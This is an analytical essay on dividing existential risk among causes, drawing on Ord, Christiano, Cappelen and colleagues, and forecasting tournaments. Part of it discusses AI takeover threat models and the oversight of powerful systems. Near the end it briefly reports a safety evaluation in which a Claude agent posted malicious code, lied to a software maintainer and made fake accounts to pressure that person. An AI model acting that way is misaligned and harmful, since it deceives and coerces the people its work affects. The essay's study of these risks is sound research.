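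Futerman uses a peanut allergy to explain what a list of hazards leaves out. The peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. How people respond also affects the outcome. A society's vulnerabilities can make many hazards more dangerous, but a table with one row per hazard has no separate place for them. Climate change, for example, might weaken governments, disrupt food supplies and displace people, leaving the world less able to cope with later hazards.

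In a discussion of the talk, a critic asked Futerman to estimate the existential risk due to climate change. Futerman replied that he did not think "existential risk due to X" really exists. But he estimated that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to overall risk. He put overall risk between 0.01% and 10%, though he had little confidence in most methods of quantifying it. So Futerman rejects cause shares but accepts something close to a removal effect. The low end of his range for climate change is also small, so he can object to the simple approach without believing that climate change is a major danger.

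Another commenter thought that claims about complexity might be impossible to disprove, and asked for a model that explains something the simpler approach cannot. Part of this dispute can be restated as a question about the size of the overlap number, m. If Futerman is right that one set of weaknesses can lead to many kinds of collapse, sufficient failures might often coincide, which would raise m. If most catastrophes would have only one sufficient cause, m is near 1 and the simple approach gives nearly the right failure probabilities, even if the route to each failure is complicated. The overlap number does not cover catastrophes that need several causes acting together.

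Futerman also credits the researcher Anders Sandberg with picturing risks as a network, with a densely connected core and a periphery where hazards have few links to one another. This picture allows for both approaches, since the simple one works well in the periphery. An asteroid is a plausible example of a peripheral hazard, because international tension has no effect on its orbit, though it might affect whether anyone manages to deflect it. On this view, the disagreement is about how much of the total risk lies in the core.

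### Ord on risk factors

Ord's table divides the total by hazard, which he called "one way of cutting up the total amount of risk" in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. Another way is to ask how far the total would fall if some harmful condition, which Ord calls a risk factor, disappeared. The EA Forum entry *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it. A risk factor need not be able to destroy humanity on its own.

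Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses that it contributes a tenth of the total risk, which is some 17,000 times the risk in his table from asteroids and comets. Yet he observed that people concerned about existential risk tend to see someone who works on asteroids as one of their own, and may not feel that way about someone trying to reduce tension between China and America. The two kinds of work can be compared directly in percentage points of risk, even though asteroids are a single hazard and tension between great powers affects many.

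The contributions of risk factors do not have to add up to the total, because they overlap. Suppose that ending great-power rivalry would lower P by 2 points, and that building much better international institutions would also lower it by 2 points. Doing both might lower it by only 3, because they would prevent some of the same catastrophes. Ord explained that each figure assumes nobody has eliminated any of the other factors. A long list of risk factors therefore imposes no limit like the counting bound. Ten factors could each account for a fifth of the total risk, even though those shares add up to twice the total.

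Ord is more doubtful about double catastrophes, which require two disasters to happen. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. Versions of the events large enough to interact will usually be even rarer. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had found it hard to make such combinations add much to the total risk unless the events were correlated, but that he was open to others constructing more worrying cases.

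The same arithmetic limits the overlap between sufficient failures, and the qualification about correlation is important in both cases. Suppose two events can happen only under a shared condition, which has a probability of 2% and gives each event a separate 50% chance. Each event then has a probability of 1 in 100, and both occur with a probability of 1 in 200, fifty times as high as if the events were unrelated. The Fréchet limits allow a joint probability of up to 1 in 100, if one event never happens without the other. So Ord's calculation is a good reason to be sceptical of stories that merely place two disasters side by side, but it does not apply to failures with a powerful common cause.

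How much a risk factor matters also depends on which hazards it affects. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed out that a factor can add a lot to the total risk by making a large risk somewhat worse. Ord considered a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that multiplied another risk by ten. If the other risk is natural pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 10,000, this adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the total. If extreme climate change instead raised the risk from engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30, by only half, it would add about 0.08 percentage points.

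Ord thought the more promising route was through stress on governments and international institutions. He suggested that even a middling amount of climate change might increase the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth. Using the figures in his table, that increase would be about 1.2 percentage points. This is twelve times the risk he listed for climate change itself, and slightly above his guess of 0.1 to 1 point for its whole effect as a risk factor. Ord presented these numbers as a sketch and wanted a more robust discussion of them.

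### One defence against many hazards

The case for a common cause is stronger if we can say how it would operate. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, provide a mechanism by asking what a hazard would have to get past in order to kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience allows enough people to survive and recover even after a global catastrophe. If c is the probability that a hazard gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience, the probability p that it causes extinction is

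p = c × g × e.

The same defences can protect against many hazards. Stored food could help people survive the dark, cold years after either an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Rapid detection and ready emergency plans help against many disasters that spread in stages. Prevention often depends on cooperation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that when many people knowingly take part in a harmful activity, as with greenhouse gas emissions, the underlying problem is a failure to coordinate. They note that wars involve a similar failure, because the two sides do not reach a settlement that would be better for both.

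Weak coordination can also damage the second defence. Countries find it harder to respond jointly when they communicate poorly, cannot tell whether others are keeping their promises, or have lost trust in one another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war that never becomes a global catastrophe but weakens many defences by making cooperation harder. They call such conditions underlying risk factors.

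Because the three probabilities multiply, moderate damage to each defence can greatly increase the risk. If poor coordination doubles c, g and e for a hazard, extinction from that hazard becomes eight times as likely, and the same condition could affect a dozen hazards at once. This is slightly less than the tenfold increase in the second version of the coordination example, where P rose substantially but the overlap number stayed near 1. The layers therefore explain well how a shared condition could raise the total, but they support a large overlap number only if the weakened defences leave several hazards with a good chance of causing extinction.

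One disaster can also damage the defences against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra traffic to it, so controllers could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Defences can weaken without any obvious event too, as economies become more specialised and countries depend more on one another. These slow stresses can build up until several parts of a system fail together.

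Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not estimate how much any of this matters, and they state that they did not consider interactions between different risks or between the defences. Their formula gives the probability of extinction from one hazard at a time. To find the overlap number, we would also need to know how often the hazards that get through do so in the same century.

More recent work supports the idea that the same strengths help against many threats. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) argues that a civilisation that avoids lesser catastrophes or handles them well will have more resources, better coordination and better foresight when it faces a threat of extinction. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) compares how well different places could withstand seven kinds of hazard, including nuclear war, large eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics. Good governance, isolation, self-sufficiency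 and decentralisation recur as advantages. But no place is resilient against everything, and many of the advantages conflict. Even Australia, which does well in the widest range of scenarios, would depend on international cooperation and trade.

### Coordination that makes things worse

Better coordination need not make every failure less likely. The forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) describes how tension between great powers could raise other risks without leading to war. It could make treaties and joint precautions harder to agree on and lead governments to rush the development of dangerous weapons. But a divided world might also be more resilient, because countries would be less likely to make the same mistake. For example, the Covid-19 pandemic could have been worse if every country had adopted policies like those of the United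 States. Tension might also speed up work on defensive technology.

This matters for the overlap number because a shared policy can itself be a common cause of failures. If all countries adopt the same flawed safeguard, it may fail everywhere at once, whereas a variety of safeguards makes total failure less likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly warn that closer ties between countries, if poorly managed, can increase the risk of failures that spread through the whole system. The coordination example leaves out these risks because it assumes that good coordination makes all ten failures less likely.

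The size of the effect is also hard to estimate. The model by poppinfresh puts the chance that war between great powers causes an existential disaster by 2100 at between 1% and 2%. That is close to Ord's guess of 1.7 points for great-power war as a risk factor, but the two figures measure different things. The model adds up specific ways that war itself could cause such a disaster. It leaves out the effect of tension on other risks, which is the part most relevant to a common cause, because poppinfresh was too uncertain about it. Ord's guess includes the benefits of greater cooperation. The similarity between the figures is therefore weak support for Ord's.

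### Why planners still separate the causes

Even if hazards share causes, treating them separately has practical advantages. A commenter on Harth's post argued that science makes progress by isolating factors, and that direct effects are much easier to reason about than indirect ones. The commenter also warned that a climate policy might slow economic growth and so leave society less able to cope with other problems. Harth thought this warning supported his view, because someone who looked only at "risk from climate change" would miss that harm. He added that someone asking about total contributions can still isolate a factor, but can't ignore any of its effects. The commenter replied that nobody can look more than fifty years ahead without ignoring some effects.

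Harth correctly describes what a complete answer would include, but as the commenter says, nobody can produce one. An estimate of direct effects alone is still useful, as long as the person using it remembers what it leaves out and doesn't take a small direct effect as proof that the whole effect is small.

Ord had a different worry about his own concept. Almost anything worthwhile, including better education, might lower existential risk a little. Koehler suggested that people could use this to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, and Ord agreed that this was the kind of danger he meant. He feared that effort would spread across large, popular causes, where one more person adds little, instead of going to neglected hazards, where targeted work can achieve more. In the coordination example, making coordination reliably good is worth far more than eliminating one failure, but could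 also be far harder.

Separate hazards also require different expertise. A scheme for deflecting asteroids would not stop a laboratory leak, even if both depend on international agreement. A commenter on Futerman's talk noted that government departments, academic fields and campaign groups are organised by hazard, and that specialists in nuclear weapons barely interact even with specialists in biological weapons. Advice about the vulnerability of civilisation as a whole may therefore lack the obvious recipient that advice about a particular hazard has, but it can reveal allies a specialist would overlook, such as officials responsible for food supplies.

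Ord, responding to the same talk, defended starting with a simple model and adding complications only where they correct a serious fault. He argued that the true situation is always more complicated than the model, so a complication should add enough accuracy to justify the loss of clarity. Futerman, who did not claim that the simple approach was wrong, compared it to Newtonian physics, which is incomplete but makes progress on many problems easier.

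The counting bound needs only a fairly small complication. A planner can keep one row for each hazard but estimate each failure probability twice, under poor coordination and under good coordination, and then estimate how likely poor coordination is. If the failures are otherwise roughly independent, the planner can use those figures to calculate P, the overlap number and the effect of removing any one failure. The estimates would still be rough, but they would show whether poor coordination makes several failures likely together or only makes each one somewhat less unlikely.

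## How large the total is

The counting bound limits the k-th largest share to P/k, so doubling P doubles every limit. The proof does not determine P. Christiano's version of the argument does not establish the total either, because it assumes that a good part of the future's expected value survives. Some researchers have defended that assumption directly. Others have estimated P by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, or by asking forecasters. Their estimates range from 1% to nearly 50%, partly because they cover different outcomes.

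### Fragile and robust worlds

In issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Christiano's 2019 argument that few things can reduce the future's expected value by a tenth. The commenter TurnTrout granted that large losses must be rare if the future has substantial expected value, but asked why we should assume that the future isn't bleak. TurnTrout thought that good general arguments for this assumption existed, but that Christiano had not given one.

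The reply, which the researcher Richard Ngo called "Paul's argument", compares two kinds of possible world. Fragile worlds contain a hundred things that each cut value by 10%, and robust worlds contain none. Robust worlds therefore hold at least 10,000 times as much value, so they dominate any calculation of expected value unless we are very confident that our world is fragile. Similarly, if things could go well in several ways within a single world, the more robust ways supply almost all the expected value.

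Rafael Harth, who also objected to dividing existential risk by cause, answered that this argument is about where value comes from, not what is probable. Another commenter gave the example of a person falling from a 90-storey building. Nearly all the expected value is in cases where someone happens to have put up a net, but the person will almost certainly die.

A worked case shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose there is an even chance that our world is fragile. In a fragile world, a hundred independent hits each have a 10% chance of destroying everything. In a robust world there are no hits. The chance of surviving all hundred is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so a fragile world almost always ends in catastrophe. Therefore

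P = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^100) ≈ 50%.

Each hit has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Dividing P equally among the hundred possible hits gives each a cause share of 0.5%, so each hit is ten times as likely as its cause share. The overlap number is 10 because an average catastrophe in a fragile world involves ten hits. Yet robust worlds account for 99.997% of the expected value.

Christiano's claim about value is true in this example. Removing one hit would raise the expected value by only about three parts in a million, because another of the hundred nearly always strikes anyway. No hit comes close to reducing the future's expected value by 10%. But it would be badly wrong to conclude that each hit is improbable or that P is small.

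Changing the chance that the world is fragile makes the point more clearly.

| Chance that the world is fragile | P | Probability of each hit | Expected value held by robust worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 9.9% | 99.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 10% | 79% |

Robust worlds hold nearly all the value whether P is 10% or 99%, so we can infer almost nothing about P from where the value lies.

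Harth pointed out that our survival so far does not favour a robust world if most of the dangers come from emerging technology, because fragile and robust worlds would have had the same history up to now. Survival would be evidence of robustness if some of the hits were already behind us. If humanity had already faced 20 of the hundred, a fragile world would have had only a 12% chance of lasting this long, and a 50% probability that the world is fragile would fall to about 11%.

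Harth also suspected that most worlds are alike, so that either perhaps 99.99% are robust or perhaps 99.99% are fragile. Shah replied that if the two possibilities are equally likely, the one where most worlds are robust still supplies the vast majority of the expected value, and Harth agreed. P also stays at about 50%, because the overall chance of living in a fragile world is still one half. The researcher Wei Dai thought the kind of uncertainty might still matter, but was not sure how.

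Ngo accepted the argument but wanted summaries of Christiano's interviews to explain that his probabilities were weighted by value, since most readers would assume they were ordinary ones. Someone replied that "probability" already has a meaning and that people should not use the word for anything else. That complaint is correct for the counting bound, because P in P/k must be the ordinary probability of catastrophe, and a value-weighted figure could be far too low.

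The commenter Ofer doubted that value-weighting has clear practical implications. If robust worlds turn out well whatever anyone does, effort makes no difference there, and people should act as if their world were fragile. The worked case meets this condition because its robust worlds contain nothing to prevent.

When Shah posted the same issue on the EA Forum, a commenter imagined ten death stars, each very likely to obliterate the Earth. Each cuts the future's remaining expected value by 90%, from 100 to 10, then from 10 to 1, and so on, so all ten can do this without bringing the value to zero. Christiano's limit excludes this case only if we already believe that much more than a ten-billionth of the value survives.

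A second commenter supposed that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each guarantee a catastrophe unless people worked to prevent it. Solving one or two would then achieve nothing, while solving all three would be enormously valuable. Each failure probability is 100% and each removal effect is zero. The supposition is extreme, as the commenter said, but Christiano's argument cannot rule it out without a separate reason to think that P is well below 100%.

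### Conditions for disaster and conditions for survival

One way to look for such a reason is to break the route to disaster into steps. The EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes two ways to do this. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so P is at most the probability of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so P is at least the probability of the most likely one.

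The entry's example of a conjunctive model is a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith lists six conditions that must all be true for an existential catastrophe to occur. The entry's example of a disjunctive model is a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, who argues that any one of several conditions could cause such a catastrophe, so humanity has to avoid all of them to survive.

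The choice of model can matter more than the probability of any one step. Suppose there are six steps, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. P is 0.8^6, or 26%, if disaster requires all six steps, and 74% if survival does.

Splitting one step into two should not change the result, because the two new probabilities should multiply to the old one. A step at 80%, for example, becomes two at about 89%. If an analyst instead gives both new steps 80%, their product falls to 64% without any new evidence. This error makes P too low in a conjunctive model and too high in a disjunctive one, and it grows with each step split this way.

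Real disasters can combine both patterns. For example, a disaster might need either C₁ and C₂ together or C₃ alone. If the three are independent, with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 10%, then P is 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.025, or 32.5%. Christiano's reasoning in the AI Impacts interview also combined both patterns. He described his two difficulties with alignment as "disjunctive", since either could create a real problem, but a catastrophe also required every saving throw to fail.

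P can be divided only among causes in the disjunctive parts of a model. Six necessary conditions are all present in every disaster, so limiting each one to P/6 would be a mistake. In the conjunctive example above, the first condition has a probability of 80%, although P is 26%. A conjunctive model is better suited to estimating one row of a table, such as the row for AI.

### Estimating doom from stories of survival

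In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also use a conjunctive model, but they build it from the ways humanity might escape. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise fails, and they identify two main ways each could fail.

| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
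|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Capabilities, talent and investment are all growing |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, and the whole world would have to agree |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare humanity | Resources are scarce, and humans will try to control the systems |
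| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

They treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent doom. To estimate the probability of doom, an analyst estimates how likely the first layer is to fail, then how likely each later layer is to fail given that the earlier ones have, and multiplies the four probabilities. If each of these is 50%, the probability of doom is 1/16, or 6.25%.

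The probabilities have to be conditional. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a person stranded on an island. Two companies might each send a boat, and the person can board only one. Whichever company gets the credit for the rescue, what matters about the second is how likely it is to send a boat if the first does not. That probability could be much lower than the second company's usual rate, for instance because a storm that kept the first boat in port could keep the second there too.

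Failures of the four layers could be related in the same way. A race between developers might prevent a ban and also leave less time for work on alignment and oversight. Suppose the first layer has a 50% chance of failing, but each later layer has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have failed. The probability of doom is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 26%, about four times the earlier figure.

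Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out any significant risk. If all four layers are equally reliable, a probability of doom below 1% requires each to have at least a 68% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed. A probability below 0.1% requires at least 82%. Whether 68% is unreasonable is debatable, but 82% is certainly a lot to claim for each of four untried safeguards.

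The results from Cappelen and colleagues are not directly comparable with Ord's row for AI. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years instead of a century. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

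In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that this method gives only an upper limit on the probability of doom, because an analyst may overlook some ways of surviving. For example, a world might have many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them unaligned with human goals. None could seize control because the others would stop it, much as no single human has been able to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues class such worlds under oversight, but Dung considers them an odd fit because people may have no control over the systems.

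Adding a fifth story for "anything else" would make the list complete, but an analyst cannot sensibly estimate the chance of scenarios that nobody has thought of. Broadening one of the four stories helps only if the analyst considers the extra scenarios when choosing a number. If humanity would survive through one of the missing stories in 30% of the cases where the other four fail, the 6.25% estimate should be about 4.4%.

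The traditional approach has the opposite weakness. It estimates the probability of particular routes to doom, so overlooking a route makes the total too low. Dung therefore recommends using it for a lower limit and the other method for an upper limit. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong.

Dung would combine several routes to catastrophe by adding their probabilities after adjusting for overlap. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each contribute 10%, then 9% (the second without the first), then 8.1% (the third without the first two), for a total of 27.1%. These adjusted figures are cause shares if each catastrophe is assigned to the first route on the list that applies.

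The counting bound needs the upper limit. If AI doom has a probability of at most 10%, no more than two routes to it can have shares of 5% or more, even if the analyst cannot list the routes. But Dung's limit avoids only the error of leaving out stories. It can still be below the true probability if the analyst ignores how the failure of one layer affects the next, as the difference between 6.25% and 26% shows.

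### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Another approach is to ask many people to estimate both the total probability of catastrophe and the probability from each cause. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years, and 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

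Participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, initially within their own group and later with members of the other group. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts.

A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the population falling below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The expert figure for each named cause comes from specialists in that cause, while the expert total comes from all the experts.

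| | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Sum of these three | 6.9% | 23% | 0.46% | 4.6% |
| Total from any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The figures for individual causes match the totals only roughly. The experts' three figures for catastrophe add up to more than their total for all causes. This could be because specialists worry more than other experts about their own subject, or because the figures overlap. A war and a pandemic could each kill a tenth of humanity in the same century, so the figures are closer to failure probabilities than to cause shares. For extinction, the superforecasters' three figures add up to less than half of their total. They may have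 had other causes in mind, or the gap may exist only because the figures are medians.

Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates together. Experts still put the probability of extinction at six times the superforecasters' figure, so the counting bound gives a limit on each cause that is also six times as high.

In 2025 the institute scored the short-term questions that had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who did well on the short-term questions did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so the scores do not show which total is better.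 They are a reason to distrust the low figures for AI, though, because the forecasters who gave those figures had expected much slower progress.

### Christiano's 2023 breakdown

In 2023 Christiano published his own probabilities for both a total and its parts. The total was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

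| Outcome | Christiano's estimate (2023) |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but more advanced AI that they build later does | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up exactly, so they can be treated like cause shares. However, their time horizons do not quite match, because the 7% is for a takeover "some day further down the line" and Christiano included all of it in the ten-year total.

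The last outcome covers a wide range of failures, including a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and humanity driving itself crazy. Without it, the total would fall to 31%. The same futures can also be divided by whether most people die. Christiano put the chance that most humans die within the ten years at 20%, with 11 points from an AI takeover and 9 from other causes. So he expected about half of takeovers to leave most people alive.

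Christiano's 22% chance of takeover could fit with his earlier interviews, in which he estimated losses of 10% to 20% of expected value. He wrote that a takeover might not be an objectively terrible future, although he thought it would be pretty bad on average. If the average takeover removed half of the future's value, a 22% chance of one would reduce expected value by 11%. The earlier estimates also covered only failures of alignment.

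Christiano said his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for AI systems built by humans was closely related to his work, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. If P ranges from 33% to 66%, the limit on the fifth-largest share ranges from 6.6% to 13.2%.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano's more recent statements are much more alarming. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also saw meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months.

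Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover. AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards. He described the risk over three years as "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because governments might slow development, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

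The coin flip is therefore a conditional probability. Calculating P also requires the chance that development continues at full speed and the risk if it doesn't. If that chance were 60% and the risk otherwise were 20%, the probability of takeover would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%. The 60% and 20% are illustrations, since Christiano gave neither figure.

A week later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. A constant risk of 10% a year would come to 27% over three years. If the first year's risk were 10%, reaching 50% over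 three years would require a risk of about 25% in each of the next two, which is consistent with his remark in Toronto that much of the danger lies further in the future.

Christiano attributed his alarm to the previous three to six months, which he said had looked roughly as one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). One of his examples was a safety evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, lied to the human maintainer of a software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person.

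In the 2019 AI Impacts interview, Christiano said that evidence on whether more powerful systems would behave well only in order to turn on people later, despite modest efforts to prevent it, could change his mind. The Claude incident is only partly evidence of that, because the agent deceived people to complete a task it had been given, not to hide a goal of its own through training. But it did treat a human as an obstacle and try to mislead them, and Christiano's first estimate had relied partly on expecting people to try to build systems that do what they want.

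These are one researcher's judgements, and the tournament shows how far informed people can disagree. They matter here because Christiano made the argument that few things can be so damaging. He has since raised his estimate for one cause to a level that would have made up most of the 2019 total.

### What a larger total does to the bound

The table applies the counting bound to the totals above. Those totals are for different outcomes, ranging from extinction to a permanently worse future, so the rows show how the bound changes with P, not how much people disagree about the same event.

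| Estimate | P | Most causes with a share of at least 5% | Limit on the fifth-largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0 | 0.2% |
| Experts, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1 | 1.2% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 16.7% | 3 | 3.3% |
| Christiano (2023), irreversible damage within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 9 | 9.2% |

The bound gives anyone who accepts the superforecasters' total a strong reason to doubt that a single hazard has an extinction risk of several per cent. Christiano's total is large enough for nine different causes to have a probability of 5% each, so with that total the bound rules out little that anyone has proposed.

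However, a larger total loosens the limit on every cause only if the increase could belong to any of them. Suppose an analyst keeps Ord's estimates but raises the one for AI from 10% to 50%. The sum rises from 19% to 59%, and the plain limit on the fifth-largest share rises from 3.8% to 11.8%. But the other causes still add up to 9%. Since AI is the largest cause, the fifth-largest overall is the fourth-largest of the others, so its share can be at most 2.25%, as before.

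The risk of an early catastrophe can reduce the shares of later ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years, and all other hazards together have a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe later in the century if no takeover happens. Under the first-sufficient-cause rule, the other hazards' combined share is 0.5 × 9%, or 4.5%. That is half what it would be without the takeover risk, although these hazards are just as dangerous in a world that avoids a takeover.

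Rapid progress in AI could also make the other hazards worse. Christiano's 2023 estimates included a 9% chance that most people die for reasons other than a takeover, either as a direct result of building powerful AI or during the rapid change soon afterwards. If AI progress raises the probability of destructive war as well as of takeover, an analyst who increases only the AI row leaves part of the danger out of P.

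## How the list of causes changes each cause's share

People who agree on P can still disagree about each cause's share because they divide the causes differently. If P is 20% and the listed causes are AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and everything else, an analyst with no reason to favour any of them might give each 5%. If the analyst replaces the AI entry with five scenarios, such as a sudden takeover by an AI system or the deliberate misuse of one, an equal division gives each of the eight entries 2.5%. AI's total share then rises from 5% to 12.5% without any new evidence about AI.

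Both calculations use the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and showed how it can go wrong. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" would also each get one half. But a book can be only one of these three colours, and their probabilities add up to 150%. This violates the counting bound, since at most two exclusive possibilities can each have a probability of one half, but the bound doesn't determine which list of colours is right.

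The bound holds for any list of exclusive causes, but what it limits depends on what the list counts as one cause. Suppose AI accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points and the other three causes account for 5, 3 and 2. If the analyst splits AI into five scenarios of 2% each, the largest entry falls to 5%, and a reader who applied that maximum to AI as a whole would underestimate its probability by half. Merging causes has the opposite effect. A list with only two entries, natural and human-made, would put nearly all of Ord's total in one of them. A claim such as "at most two causes can reach 10%" therefore means little unless the list is specified.

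An equal division is defensible only if the list meets three conditions. The entries must exclude one another, which usually requires a rule for mixed cases. Together they must cover every way a catastrophe could happen, so the list needs a catch-all for everything not named. And the analyst must have no reason to expect one entry to account for more of the probability than another. "AI" and "an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across" fail this last condition, because AI covers many different routes to disaster and the asteroid covers one. The catch-all is hard to compare with any other entry, since nobody knows how many hazards it contains.

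Analysts must judge whether the entries are comparable, but they can do a simple check by repeating the estimate with a different list. If AI's share moves from 5% to 12.5%, the number came mostly from the list. If it barely moves, the analyst is probably relying on evidence about AI. Few people divide a total exactly equally, but experiments show that the list affects their answers even when they are free to give any figures.

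### How lists affect people's judgements

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to estimate how many of every 100 failures of a car to start belonged to each branch of a diagram. One group's diagram had six named kinds of fault, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh branch for all other problems. This group gave the catch-all about 8 failures. Another group's diagram left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches 39 failures, so the second group should have given the catch-all about 47, but they gave it only 14. They put most of the missing failures on the branches they could still see. The battery, for instance, went from 26 to 43.

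People who divide a total among causes may therefore give too much to the causes on the list and too little to the catch-all. The problem is probably worse for existential risk than for cars. Most drivers have heard of an ignition system, but a list of existential risks may omit hazards that nobody has thought of. If probability that belongs to unnamed causes goes to the named ones, the named causes' shares can all be too high even when the total is right and the shares add up to it.

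The effect persisted even among car mechanics with an average of 15 years of experience, whose results Tversky and Koehler (1994) discuss in *Support Theory*. The mechanics put the chance that the fault was something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine at 22%. When the question listed those other faults separately, their probabilities added up to 44%.

Tversky and Koehler found the same pattern in their own experiments. They asked Stanford undergraduates to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to a given cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but the average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The average estimate for unnatural causes was 32%, but the estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. Together, the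 six detailed estimates total 126%, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive causes cannot add up to more than 100%.

Their explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. They call the strength of that evidence support, s, and model the judged probability of A as opposed to B as

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of A usually increases their combined support, so s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂). For example, if "AI" has a support of 2 and everything else has 8, AI gets 20%. If two AI scenarios are named instead, with a support of 1.5 each, and everything else still has 8, together they get 3/11, or 27%. A longer list can also make the answer more accurate. About 92% of deaths were natural, so the students' estimates became more accurate when the natural causes were listed and less accurate when the unnatural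 ones were.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied a related bias. They proposed that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Across five studies, answers were too close to equal shares, whatever list the participants had received. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

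The earlier list of causes can illustrate how much this might matter. Suppose an analyst's evidence supports giving AI 10 percentage points of a 20% total, but the analyst moves only halfway there from equal shares.

| | AI as one entry of four | AI as five entries of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 12.5% |
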